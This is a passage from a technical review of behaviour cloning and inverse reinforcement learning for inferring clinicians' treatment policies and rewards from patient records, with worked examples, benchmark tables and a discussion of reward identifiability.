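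The requirement that the candidates include the expert's policy is especially doubtful for hospitals. It can fail, for example, when the expert uses the full history and the model sees only the current state. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) constructs problems where the requirement fails and log-likelihood training picks a candidate whose error grows with the number of steps, even though a good candidate exists. It also proves that no training objective that adds up losses step by step can avoid this growth in general.

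*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that imitate an expert who sees more than they do. In simulated walking tasks, imitation became less competitive with trial-and-error learning as the researchers added more random noise to the movements. Patients also respond somewhat unpredictably to treatment, so the result is a reason to worry about clones trained on incomplete charts.

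Mistakes in the records cause another problem if the learner is meant to match the expert without them. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the learner knows how often and in what way the expert slips. If the expert has a 5% chance of a random slip each hour, about 8.5% of 48-hour stays contain no slips, but at 20% the share falls to about one in 45,000. Asking the same error-prone expert what to do in states the learner reaches reduces the growth from exponential to polynomial.

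Drug doses can make this harder because they vary continuously. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), errors can then grow exponentially with the horizon even in apparently benign systems, although enough variation in the expert's actions can prevent this. Analysts can also divide doses into levels, as Sun and Tang did for sepsis, but this adds a rounding error, which *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) accounts for.

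### Policies that clinicians can read

Clinicians can't easily see how a recurrent network uses a patient's results, even if it predicts well. Researchers have developed more readable models and tested them on predicting whether doctors order an MRI brain scan at each visit in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) and on predicting antibiotic prescriptions in MIMIC-III. ADNI is a database of patients with and without dementia.

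Pace and colleagues' POETREE uses a decision tree that adapts over time. At each branching point, a patient with measurements and history x goes right with probability σ(w·x + b), where w and b are fitted numbers and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Each endpoint, or leaf, gives a probability for every action, a prediction of the next measurements, and a summary of the patient's history, which goes back into the same tree at the next visit. Training starts with a small tree and keeps a new branch only if it improves predictions on separate validation data. To make the tree readable, the researchers keep only the largest weight at each branching point, so that each branch depends on whether one variable is above or below a threshold.

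POETREE was fitted to data from 1,625 ADNI patients and 4,222 intensive-care patients. Its AUROC was 0.62 for predicting scans and 0.68 for predicting antibiotics. In the scan tree, a patient with a small hippocampus (a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease) and moderate symptoms is likely to get another scan, while one with confirmed dementia is not, which resembles published guidance. Five UK clinicians rated how well they could understand the decision process, giving POETREE 8.3 out of 10, a simple tree without history 9.3, and a recurrent network 0.3.

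Pace and colleagues also used the tree to look for unusual decisions. At 8.4% of visits, it predicted a scan with 90% certainty but the doctor didn't order one. The tree is probably overconfident. If its probabilities were calibrated, at most a tenth of such confident predictions would be wrong, so it would have to make them at 84% or more of all visits. Its Brier score would then be below 0.12, but it was 0.18. Some of the flagged visits therefore probably reflect ordinary variation in doctors' decisions.

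Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, model what the doctor believes about the patient. Their method, INTERPOLE, represents a belief b as probabilities that the patient is healthy, has mild cognitive impairment or has dementia. After action a and test result z, the doctor's belief in each condition s′ becomes

b′(s′) ∝ O(z|a,s′) Σ T(s′|s,a) b(s), summed over the previous conditions s

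T describes how the doctor expects the disease to progress, and O describes how likely the doctor thinks each result is in each condition. Neither has to be correct. Each action also has a reference point μ_a among the possible beliefs, and the doctor tends to choose the action whose point is closest:

π(a|b) ∝ exp(−η‖b − μ_a‖²)

A larger η makes the boundaries between actions sharper.

Keeping beliefs separate from boundaries matters when a doctor misjudges a test's accuracy. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy, and declares the patient healthy after one negative result. Healthy patients test negative 90% of the time. If the doctor thinks that 10% of sick patients also test negative, the result makes the doctor 90% confident that the patient is healthy. If the real figure is 30%, an analyst who uses that figure would conclude that the doctor was willing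 to act on 75% confidence. In a similar simulation, INTERPOLE correctly recovered a threshold of about 90%, while a method that first estimated the test's real accuracy put the threshold at about 70%.

On records of 1,737 ADNI patients, INTERPOLE had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.61 for a recurrent network. The fitted beliefs suggested that 6.5% of patients were diagnosed late, and that 19% of scans would have changed the doctor's belief very little whatever the result. Nobody recorded the doctors' actual beliefs, so these findings can help choose cases to audit, but they don't prove poor care. All nine clinicians in a survey preferred the belief histories to the raw sequence of tests and actions, and seven preferred the decision boundaries to a reward function.

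Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, give each patient a simple linear rule that changes at every step:

log odds of treatment = θ_t · x_t, where θ_t = g(earlier measurements and actions)

Clinicians can directly read the weights θ_t on the current measurements x_t. A recurrent network g produces these weights, so clinicians can see today's rule but not exactly how the patient's history led to it. A second version also gives every past measurement a visible weight.

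The main method scored 0.72 for scans (1,605 ADNI patients) and 0.82 for antibiotics (4,195 patients). The weights showed that patients who got antibiotics the day before were likely to get them again. Among those patients, high creatinine, a possible sign of kidney damage, made doctors less likely to continue.

| Model | Source of the scores | Scans: AUROC | Scans: Brier | Antibiotics: AUROC | Antibiotics: Brier |
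|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POETREE | Pace and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| INTERPOLE | Hüyük and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.17 | – | – |
| INTERPOLE | Pace and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Recurrent network | Pace and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Patient-specific linear rules | Deuschel and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Recurrent network | Deuschel and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
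| Ordinary logistic regression | Deuschel and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

The linear rules score higher than the other readable models, but their real lead is smaller than the table shows. Deuschel and colleagues took the scores for POETREE and INTERPOLE from the earlier papers. On almost the same antibiotics task, recurrent networks scored 0.67 in one paper and 0.83 in the other, so much of the gap between POETREE and the linear rules may come from differences in training and data preparation. The scan task is also fairly simple, since a separate logistic regression for each combination of earlier findings scored 0.71, nearly as high as the linear rules.

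### Building a treatment policy from common practice

Patients often stay on the same treatment from one visit to the next, and a single decision tree can use most of its branches to capture that pattern. Matsson and colleagues therefore fit one tree to predict whether the patient will switch, and another to predict which treatment a switching patient will get. Suppose the first tree gives a 10% chance of switching, and the second gives 50% to the current treatment, 30% to B and 20% to C. A switch rules out the current treatment, so B and C scale up to 60% and 40%. The combined forecast is a 90% chance of staying, 6% for B and 4% for C. A third tree predicts the patient's first treatment, which is often an easier task.

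They tested this on a registry of 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and on 11,482 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. For arthritis, the three trees together had the lowest calibration error and an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.920 for a single tree and 0.918 for a recurrent network. For sepsis, splitting the decision didn't help, and the recurrent network did slightly better, at 0.881 against 0.868. Staff adjust fluids and vasopressors continuously in sepsis, so the decision doesn't divide naturally into whether to switch and what to switch to.

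Matsson and colleagues then turn the clone into a treatment policy that always chooses the most common treatment for similar patients. Clinicians can read the policy, and it is close enough to current practice for old records to provide some evidence about it. For arthritis, they estimate that it would lower a standard disease activity score by about 1.8 points on average. For sepsis, their estimate implies about 87% survival, compared with 86% under current practice, but estimates varied by much more than that difference across random splits of the data.

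The sepsis estimate also rests on the equivalent of only 64 fully informative patients, out of 2,297 in the test data. Estimates for reinforcement learning policies rested on the equivalent of fewer than 20. The same evaluation implied 99% survival for treatments chosen at random, based on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. This shows that these estimates can be misleading when a policy departs from current practice. Matsson and colleagues also tried choosing whichever of the three most common treatments had the best recorded outcomes. The estimates for this approach were higher but rested on the equivalent of 17 arthritis patients and seven sepsis patients.

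Choosing the most common treatment works well if the clinicians who depart from it are making scattered mistakes. For example, when 80% of clinicians choose the better of two drugs, every patient gets it under this rule. But if 80% choose the worse drug, the 20% of patients who would have received the better one no longer do. The rule can also do harm when clinicians depart from the usual treatment for a good reason that isn't in the record, as the doctors did in the two-treatment example from the previous section.

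### What cloning cannot do

Cloning isn't designed to outperform its experts, because the log-likelihood doesn't measure patient outcomes. Choosing the most common action can remove some scattered errors, but it can't select a treatment that clinicians rarely use, however well it works.

A readable policy also doesn't explain why clinicians acted as they did. Deuschel and colleagues suggest that doctors stop antibiotics when creatinine is high because they worry about the kidneys. That is plausible, but the fitted weight would be the same if the doctors were following a hospital protocol without thinking about side effects. Hüyük and colleagues likewise say their method describes how a doctor effectively behaves and doesn't claim to identify the doctor's real intentions.

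Finally, cloning can't predict what clinicians will do when treatments change, as when the hospital in the running example switched to a weaker drug. Predicting the use of a new type of drug is even harder. Matsson and colleagues' arthritis model divides its predictions among eight treatment options, so a ninth would have no probability until doctors had started prescribing it and analysts had refitted the model. To predict its use before then, analysts would need to estimate how much doctors care about things like disease activity, side effects and cost.

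## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward which, unlike a cloned policy, can help to predict what clinicians will do when treatments change.

A reward can also describe behaviour with far fewer numbers than a policy. In a town with 1,000 road segments and three possible turns at the end of each, a full table of a driver's policy needs 3,000 entries for each destination, or 3 million for all 1,000 destinations. If the driver weighs time, distance and traffic in the same way on every trip, 3,000 rewards are enough, because an analyst can use them to compute the best route to any destination. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) gives this as a reason to learn rewards instead of policies.

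Knowing the reward may make it possible to do better than the expert. Clinicians in the running example restore normal pressure in 62% of cases (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). If normal pressure is all they want, giving the drug every time would raise that to 70%. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, tested this idea on a simulated helicopter. They added random errors to a good hovering controller, recorded five short flights, inferred a cost function from the flights and computed the best controller for it. By the original cost function, the new controller did at least as well as the recorded flights, and often better. However, the researchers had added the errors themselves, whereas clinicians who withhold the drug may have reasons that the record omits.

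Most methods represent the reward as a weighted sum of features, r(s,a) = w · φ(s,a). The vector φ(s,a) lists measurable things, such as whether blood pressure is normal, and w holds the unknown weights. A policy's value is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. Policies with the same totals have the same value whatever the weights are, so the algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* can match an expert's returns without recovering the expert's reward.

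### Maximum margin

The earliest methods assume that the expert's policy is the best one available. Many rewards satisfy this condition, including a reward of zero for everything, so the analyst picks the reward under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) present this as a loop. The analyst starts with any policy and finds the reward weights that maximize the expert's margin over it. The analyst then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set of alternatives, and finds new weights. The loop ends when the latest policy performs about as well as the expert's.

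The method has difficulty when no reward makes the expert's policy better than all the alternatives. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) say in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this happens quite often, because people act imperfectly and models leave out things that people respond to. It happens in the running example if normal pressure is the only feature. The clinicians' total is 0.62, compared with 0.70 for always giving the drug and 0.30 for always waiting. Any positive weight therefore makes always giving the drug better than what the clinicians did, and any negative weight makes always waiting better. The clinicians' policy is optimal only with a weight of zero, which makes all policies equally good.

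A later version, maximum margin planning, requires a larger margin over policies that differ more from the expert's, but it still needs a reward under which the expert's policy scores best. It performed poorly in the helicopter test, where no optimal flight matched the noisy recordings.

### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign a probability to every candidate reward instead of picking one. The analyst starts with a prior, which states how plausible each reward seemed before seeing any data, and updates it using softmax choice:

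P(r | records) ∝ P(r) × Π exp(Q_r(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q_r(s,b)/τ)

The product is taken over the recorded decisions. Q_r(s,a) is the value of action a in state s under reward r if the expert acts perfectly from the next step onwards. Rawat and Rust point out that this definition treats variation in choices as error. The modelled expert may make a mistake now but plans as though it will make no more.

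For example, suppose an analyst fixes the reward for normal pressure at 1 and the temperature at 0.2, and considers drug penalties of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 equally likely. If clinicians then give the drug in eight of ten cases, the probabilities become 29%, 38% and 33%, so the analyst has learned little. If they give it in 80 of 100, the probabilities become 6%, 72% and 22%. With a different temperature, the same decisions would make a different penalty most likely.

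Real problems have too many possible rewards to list. A computer can instead explore them by making small random changes to a reward and keeping or rejecting each one according to how well the new reward fits the prior and the records. This is slow because every change requires solving for the best policy again.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues also object to how this model spreads probability over long plans. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin on the same road. At the first junction both roads look equally good, so the model gives each 50%, and the two routes that share a road get 25% each. Their own model gives each route a third. Their model isn't clearly better for medicine. If one treatment leaves ten equally good ways to continue and another leaves one, it predicts the first treatment ten times out of eleven, even though doctors may not care how many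 options they have later.

### Maximum causal entropy IRL

Many policies would reproduce the observed feature totals. In this method, the analyst selects the one with the highest entropy, which adds no pattern that the totals don't require. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey prove that this policy follows softmax choice, with action values that allow for noise in later decisions as well as the current one. The reward weights are the multipliers that make the policy's feature totals match the observed ones.

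For a single decision, the update takes a few lines to derive. Set the temperature to 1, and let φ(a) be the average value of a feature after action a. If π̂(a) is the share of records with action a, the average log-likelihood of the recorded actions is

L(w) = Σ π̂(a) w φ(a) − log Σ exp(w φ(b))

The derivative of the first term is Σ π̂(a) φ(a), the average of the feature given what the clinicians did. The derivative of the second is Σ π_w(a) φ(a), the average that the model predicts with weight w. So the slope of the log-likelihood is the gap between them, and moving uphill means

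w ← w + α (observed average − predicted average)

where α is the step size. If patients reach normal pressure more often than the model predicts, the model has underestimated how much clinicians care about it, and the weight goes up.

In the running example, φ is 0.7 for the drug and 0.3 for waiting, and the observed average is 0.62. At a weight of zero, the model gives each action a probability of 50% and predicts an average of 0.50, so the gap is 0.12. The calculation below uses a step size of 10 and no drug cost.

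| Weight on normal pressure | Predicted use of the drug | Predicted share with normal pressure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.120 |
| 1.20 | 62% | 0.547 | 0.073 |
| 1.93 | 68% | 0.574 | 0.046 |
| 2.39 | 72% | 0.589 | 0.031 |
| 3.47 (limit) | 80% | 0.620 | 0 |

The gap closes when 0.4w equals log 4, so the weight w is about 3.47. This is the earlier result in different units, since a weight of 3.47 at a temperature of 1 produces the same choices as a weight of 1 at a temperature of about 0.29.

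If a second feature is added for giving the drug, and both weights start at zero and use the same step size, they settle at about 0.48 for normal pressure and 1.20 for giving the drug. The second weight oddly implies that clinicians value giving the drug for its own sake. These weights fit the 80% exactly, but so does any pair for which 0.4 times the first plus the second equals 1.39, and the algorithm reaches this pair only because it started from zero.

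For a series of decisions, each update needs two passes. The backward pass works from the last step to the first, computing action values and the softmax policy for the current weights. The forward pass starts from the patients' initial states and uses that policy and the transition probabilities to predict how often each later state and action will occur, which gives the predicted feature totals. The problem is convex, so any local optimum is also the best fit, and standard hill-climbing methods reach it.

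"Causal" refers to the order in which information arrives. The 2008 version of the method maximised entropy over whole histories, including the random responses of the environment, which makes the modelled expert too risk-seeking. Suppose one treatment has a guaranteed reward of 5, and another has a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 5, so the causal version predicts that the expert will choose each half the time. The 2008 version averages the exponentials of the rewards, so it predicts that the expert will choose the gamble 99% of the time.

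Matching outcomes can also go wrong by chance. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that matching feature totals and maximising the likelihood of the actions give the same answer with unlimited data, but the answers can differ in a finite sample if transitions are random. Suppose 60 of 100 patients recover instead of the expected 62. Matching that outcome gives a weight of 2.75 instead of 3.47, although the clinicians gave the drug just as often. For a single decision, using the expected result of each recorded action, as in the derivation above, avoids this problem. Over many steps, however, maximising the likelihood is generally not a convex problem, so a search can stop at a local maximum that is not the best solution, whereas matching totals stays convex. The same paper shows that when the environment is known and the reward is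 a weighted sum of features, the squared error in the matched weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of recorded trajectories, at least for combinations of weights that affect behaviour.

### Adversarial methods

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) keeps the entropy bonus but does away with the list of features. A computer runs the current policy and collects the states and actions that result. It then trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell these apart from the expert's. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning to adjust the policy until the discriminator mistakes its actions for the expert's, and the cycle repeats. Rawat and Rust write the objective as

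min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

D(s,a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the expert, and λ sets the size of the entropy bonus.

The discriminator's score acts as a reward during training, but it describes the expert's goals poorly. The best possible discriminator computes D = d_E/(d_E + d_π), where d_E and d_π are how often the expert and the policy visit a given state and action. Once the policy copies the expert perfectly, D is one half for every state and action the expert visits, so they all score the same. Before that, the score depends on how the training environment responds to actions, so it may be misleading in a different environment.

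Adversarial IRL (AIRL) tries to separate the reward from the environment by giving the discriminator a fixed structure:

D(s,a,s′) = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)), where f = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

After training, the analyst keeps g as the reward. The h terms, a form of potential shaping, are meant to absorb the value of reaching later states. In one test that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk and then disabled two of its legs. GAIL's policy failed completely, but with AIRL's reward the robot learned a new, crawling gait.

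AIRL's guarantee requires deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state. Treatment usually violates both conditions, because patients respond unpredictably and the reward also depends on the side effects or price of the drug chosen. Rawat and Rust note that, when rewards depend on actions, changes in g can be offset by changes in h. They describe a 2026 study of readers of serialised fiction that dealt with this by assuming that quitting the series has a reward of zero. Hospitals may have no comparable option, since stopping treatment affects the patient.

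### Route choice: plentiful data and a known map

The strongest practical evidence for IRL comes from driving. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, divided into about 13,000 trips, to fit weights for 22 features such as road type and sharp turns. On 7,403 withheld trips, the model's most likely route matched an average of 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route.

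*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* applied the same idea to a road network with 200 million states, using 110 million training trips and 360 million reward parameters, nearly all of which are separate adjustments for individual links in the network. The reported 16 to 24% improvement is in the share of trips on which the recommended route exactly matched the one driven. For driving worldwide, this share rose from 42.8% with a hand-tuned baseline to 49.6%. The 24% figure is for mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers, for which worldwide data weren't available.

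The paper also compares assumptions about choice on the same trips. The table shows exact matches for driving in nine metropolitan areas, where the hand-tuned baseline scored 42.7%.

| Method | Weighted features only | Neural network plus a reward for each link |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Mixed | 45.5% | 50.3% |

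The mixed method assumes that drivers weigh all their options for a limited number of steps and then follow the route that looks best for the rest of the trip. It did best with a limit of ten steps and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. With this much data, though, a more detailed reward improved results more than a better theory of how drivers choose. The detailed reward added more than four percentage points to every method, while the last three methods are within half a point of each other in each column.

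Some of that detail has little to do with what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which is never closed. People kept driving through, so the model learned a large positive reward for that road. This corrects the recommendations, but the reward makes up for a map error instead of reflecting a preference for the road, and it wouldn't help to predict the use of a new one. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so some drivers were presumably following its directions and not purely their own preferences.

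Even so, the result shows that IRL can work on a very large scale under favourable conditions. The researchers knew where every turn led and where every trip was heading, and they had 10 million further trips for evaluation. Drivers also choose routes every day and quickly find out how well their choices worked.

### Estimating a reward from a fixed set of records

Maximum causal entropy IRL needs transition probabilities for both passes, and GAIL and AIRL normally require trying out each new policy. Hospital researchers have no equivalent of the road map, so they have to estimate how patients respond from records of what clinicians happened to do.

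Estimating transition probabilities takes a lot of data. With 200 states and four actions, as in the low-blood-pressure study by Bovenzi and colleagues, there are 160,000 of them. A dataset of 100,000 recorded steps has, on average, fewer than one step per probability. If clinicians never took some action in some state, the records don't show what would have followed.

Biased estimates are harder to notice than gaps. In the running example, the drug raises the chance of normal pressure by 0.4. Suppose clinicians tend to give it to sicker patients and the record omits severity, so the drug appears to raise the chance by only 0.2. To explain the same 80% use, the weight on normal pressure must double to 6.93. If patients given the drug recover slightly less often than the others, say 25% against 30%, the fitted weight is about −28. The analyst would conclude that clinicians were trying to keep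 blood pressure low, when they were treating the patients who needed the drug most.

### Two-step estimators

Rust's method for the bus engines, called the nested fixed point, tries a set of reward weights, solves for the best policy, checks how well it predicts the records, and repeats. Solving for the policy each time becomes very expensive when there are many states. Hotz and Miller found a shortcut in 1993. Under softmax choice, the recorded frequencies already reveal differences in value:

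Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = τ log[ π(a|s) / π(b|s) ]

This is called the Hotz–Miller inversion. It means that analysts can start from an estimate of what clinicians do instead of repeatedly solving for what they should do. Rawat and Rust describe the estimator that follows from it, for rewards that are weighted sums of features:

1. Estimate the behaviour policy and the transition probabilities from the records.
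2. For each feature, compute the discounted total to expect after each action if clinicians then carry on as usual. Make a similar calculation for the private component of value that the analyst can't see.
3. Find the weights that best predict the recorded actions from these totals, using a form of logistic regression.

The second step requires solving one set of linear equations for each feature and one for the private component. The ventilator study by Yu and colleagues has seven weights, so it would require eight sets, each solved once.

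The inputs are the records, the features, a discount factor and usually an assumed temperature. Mistakes in the first step carry over into the weights, so the estimates are noisier than those from Rust's method. Analysts can reduce the noise by calculating a new policy from the fitted weights and repeating the last two steps. Rawat and Rust also describe a version by Adusumilli and Eckardt that estimates the totals directly from recorded states, actions and next states, without a separate model of the transitions. Their version helps when a patient's state has too many variables for a table of probabilities, but it can't correct for the hidden severity in the example above.

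### One classification and a few regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (September 2025) reduces the task to classification and regression, which most data analysts already know. The method needs records of the state, action and next state, a discount factor, and a normalising assumption that fixes part of the reward in advance. For example, the analyst might assume that the reward for waiting in each state is a known number g(s).

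The classification step is behaviour cloning, which estimates π̂(a|s). The logarithm of this policy is already a reward that reproduces the clinicians' behaviour, though an uninformative one. The regressions turn it into the reward that satisfies the normalising assumption. They do so by finding values that satisfy

Q(s,a) = log π̂(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[ Q(s′, wait) ]

The analyst begins with Q = 0 everywhere. For every record, the right-hand side gives a target number, using the next state that actually followed. A regression predicts these targets from the state and action, and its predictions become the new Q. After several rounds, the reward is

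r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Q(s, wait) + g(s)

In the original running example, nothing follows the decision, so one round is enough. If waiting has a reward of zero, the drug's reward is log 0.8 − log 0.2, or 1.39. This equals the weight of 3.47 times the 0.4 improvement in the chance of normal pressure.

An example with repeated decisions illustrates the later rounds of regression. Suppose clinicians choose every hour between giving the drug and waiting, and the episode ends when blood pressure is normal. They give the drug 80% of the time. Let γ be 0.9, and assume that an hour of waiting at low pressure has a reward of −3. Waiting leaves the pressure low with probability 0.7, so its value must satisfy Q = log 0.2 + 3 + 0.9 × 0.7 × Q. The solution is 3.76, and ten rounds of regression get within 1% of it. The value for the drug is 3.79, which makes its reward −2.97. This is almost the same as the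 reward for waiting, so the drug itself appears to carry no extra penalty. If the analyst had assumed a reward of zero for waiting, the same records would have given the drug a reward of +2.95.

The paper tests the method only in simulations. One experiment increased the number of actions from 5 to 40 while keeping the amount of data the same. An earlier method, DeepPQR, estimates part of the reward using only records of the reference action, and its mean squared error rose above 4. The new method's error stayed below 0.5 because it uses records of every action. This is encouraging for hospital data with many dose levels, but the simulated environment's transitions were deterministic.

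Rare actions can cause large errors. If clinicians take an action 1% of the time and the classifier estimates 0.1%, the logarithm of the probability is off by 2.3, more than the difference between the drug and waiting in the single-decision example. Estimates also suffer if the records rarely include the reference action or the states it leads to, or if the regression model is too simple to represent the values. The records also determine the reward only relative to the temperature, which the analyst must assume.

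Comparing the values of any two policies doesn't require the normalising assumption if patients will respond to treatment as before and the discount factor stays the same. The logarithm of the cloned policy is then enough. Another option is to use a statistical rule to choose among the rewards that fit. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the policy first and then use least squares to select one reward. They prove limits on the error even when the transition probabilities are unknown and each record depends on the one before. These limits apply to the selected reward, which may differ from the expert's actual reward.

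## Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Even with unlimited records and the right behavioural model, an analyst can infer the wrong reward. In the earlier example of hourly decisions, assuming a reward of −3 for an hour of waiting gave the drug a reward of −2.97, while assuming zero gave it +2.95. Both pairs of numbers reproduce the clinicians' 80% exactly. Many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so the analyst can't tell from the behaviour which is correct. This is called the identification problem. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether anyone could recover the coefficients of a cost function by watching a controller that minimised it.

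Doubts about how rationally people choose make the ambiguity worse. To keep the two problems apart, the calculations below fix the temperature at 1.

### Only differences in value affect choices

The Hotz–Miller inversion recovers only differences between action values. Even if we know the policy perfectly, we can therefore work out how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good either is.

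Let V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,b)) be the smoothed maximum over actions, so that Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′). Now add some amount Φ(s) to the value of every action in state s, choosing a different amount for each state if we like. The softmax formula then has an extra factor of exp(Φ(s)) above and below the line, which cancels, so the policy stays the same. V(s) also goes up by Φ(s). Putting the new values into the equation for Q and solving for the reward gives

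r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) Φ(s′)

This change is called potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. It adds Φ(s) to the reward for being in state s and subtracts γΦ(s′) for moving to the next state, s′. The amount subtracted on entering a state cancels the discounted amount added for being there, so over a whole course of treatment only the Φ of the starting state remains. The total reward of every plan from that state changes by the same amount, so the clinician has no reason to switch plans.

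Potential shaping is the only change to the reward that leaves the policy unchanged. If two rewards give the same policy, they give the same differences in value between actions, so their Q values can differ only by an amount Φ(s) that is the same for every action in state s. By the calculation above, the rewards then differ by potential shaping. Kang credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002.

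Cao and colleagues write every reward that fits a policy in one formula:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Here v can be any function of the state, and it is the value function V for that reward. v is free because the reward has more unknowns than the policy can determine. With 200 states and four actions, as in the low-blood-pressure study by Bovenzi and colleagues, a reward has 800 entries. The policy gives only three independent probabilities per state, or 600 in all, which leaves 200 numbers that no amount of data on the same decisions can determine.

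When v is zero, the reward is the logarithm of the policy, which appeared earlier as a reward that fits any behaviour. It fits because it is the clinicians' real reward with the value of every state subtracted. It doesn't explain why clinicians often give the drug, because it rewards an action more simply for being chosen more often.

### Three rewards for the same 80%

In the running example, let w be the reward for reaching normal pressure and c the penalty for giving the drug. As before, any pair (w, c) on the line 0.4w − c = 1.39 reproduces the clinicians' 80% treatment rate. The table compares three such pairs and shows what each predicts if a new drug restores normal pressure with probability 0.9 and carries the same penalty.

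| Reward | Giving the drug | Waiting | Reaching normal pressure | Use of the current drug | Use of the new drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0 | 0 | 3.47 | 80% | 89% |
| Outcome and drug cost | −1 | 0 | 5.97 | 80% | 93% |
| Logarithm of the policy | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

The log-policy reward lies on the line because only the difference between the values it gives the two actions matters. It is at the point where w is zero and the drug has a bonus of 1.39.

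Potential shaping turns the first reward into the second. This example ignores discounting over the single step and sets Φ to 0.75 at the start, 2.5 at normal pressure and zero if the pressure stays low. The reward for normal pressure rises from 3.47 to 5.97. The drug's own reward becomes 0.75 − 0.7 × 2.5 = −1, and the reward for waiting becomes 0.75 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 0. An apparent dislike of the drug may therefore reflect only a different way of dividing value between the action and its result.

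The predictions differ because the calculation used the old drug's success rate. With the new drug, the same potential would require a cost of 0.75 − 0.9 × 2.5, or −1.5, which would again give a prediction of 89%. But an analyst who has written down "the drug costs 1" will keep the cost at 1 and predict 93%.

The log-policy reward fails differently because it represents old habits as goals. Cao and colleagues connect this to economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of forecasts that assume people will keep following their old decision rules.

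### Which ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and Abate propose checking whether all the rewards that the data cannot separate lead to the same answer to the question at hand. If they do, the ambiguity doesn't matter for that question.

They apply it to three behavioural models: perfectly optimal choice, the version of softmax choice used in Bayesian IRL, and the version used in maximum causal entropy IRL. The two softmax versions leave exactly the same ambiguity, which consists of potential shaping and what Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, which means moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if the current drug works 70% of the time, an analyst could replace a flat reward of 0.7 for giving it with a reward of 1 whenever it works. The clinicians' behaviour would stay the same unless the success rate changed.

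Neither kind of ambiguity does harm as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that all the remaining rewards rank every policy in the same order. For instance, under each of the three rewards in the table, always giving the current drug is 1.39 better than always waiting. The proof assumes that the clinicians follow the softmax model.

An optimal expert's choices reveal much less about the reward than a softmax expert's. A clinician who gives the drug every time shows only that 0.4w is at least c. The problem is worse with more options. If an optimal expert always chooses drug A over drug B and waiting, the records give no evidence about which of the other two the expert would prefer if the pharmacy ran out of A. If a softmax expert had chosen A, B and waiting in 60%, 30% and 10% of cases, then under every reward that fits, the same shortage would lead to B in 75%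 of cases and waiting in 25%. This can be predicted because the records include the expert's occasional choices of B and waiting, which can look like noise.

Doubling every number in a reward leaves the best treatment unchanged, so scale doesn't matter when recommending a treatment. It does matter when predicting decisions, because at a fixed temperature, doubling the outcome-only reward raises the predicted use of the drug from 80% to 94%.

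Adding the same constant to every hour's reward also leaves the best policy unchanged if the process never ends or if every stay has the same length. But if recovery ends the stay, a large enough constant makes it worthwhile to keep the patient ill.

### Fixing one reward in advance

Economists usually deal with the problem by choosing one action in each state, called the anchor action, and assuming they know its reward. In Kang's example of Rust's bus engines, the anchor action is replacing the engine. The classification-and-regression method in the previous section does the same when it assumes a known reward for waiting. Once the anchor rewards are fixed, each state has only one possible value, and the rewards for the other actions follow.

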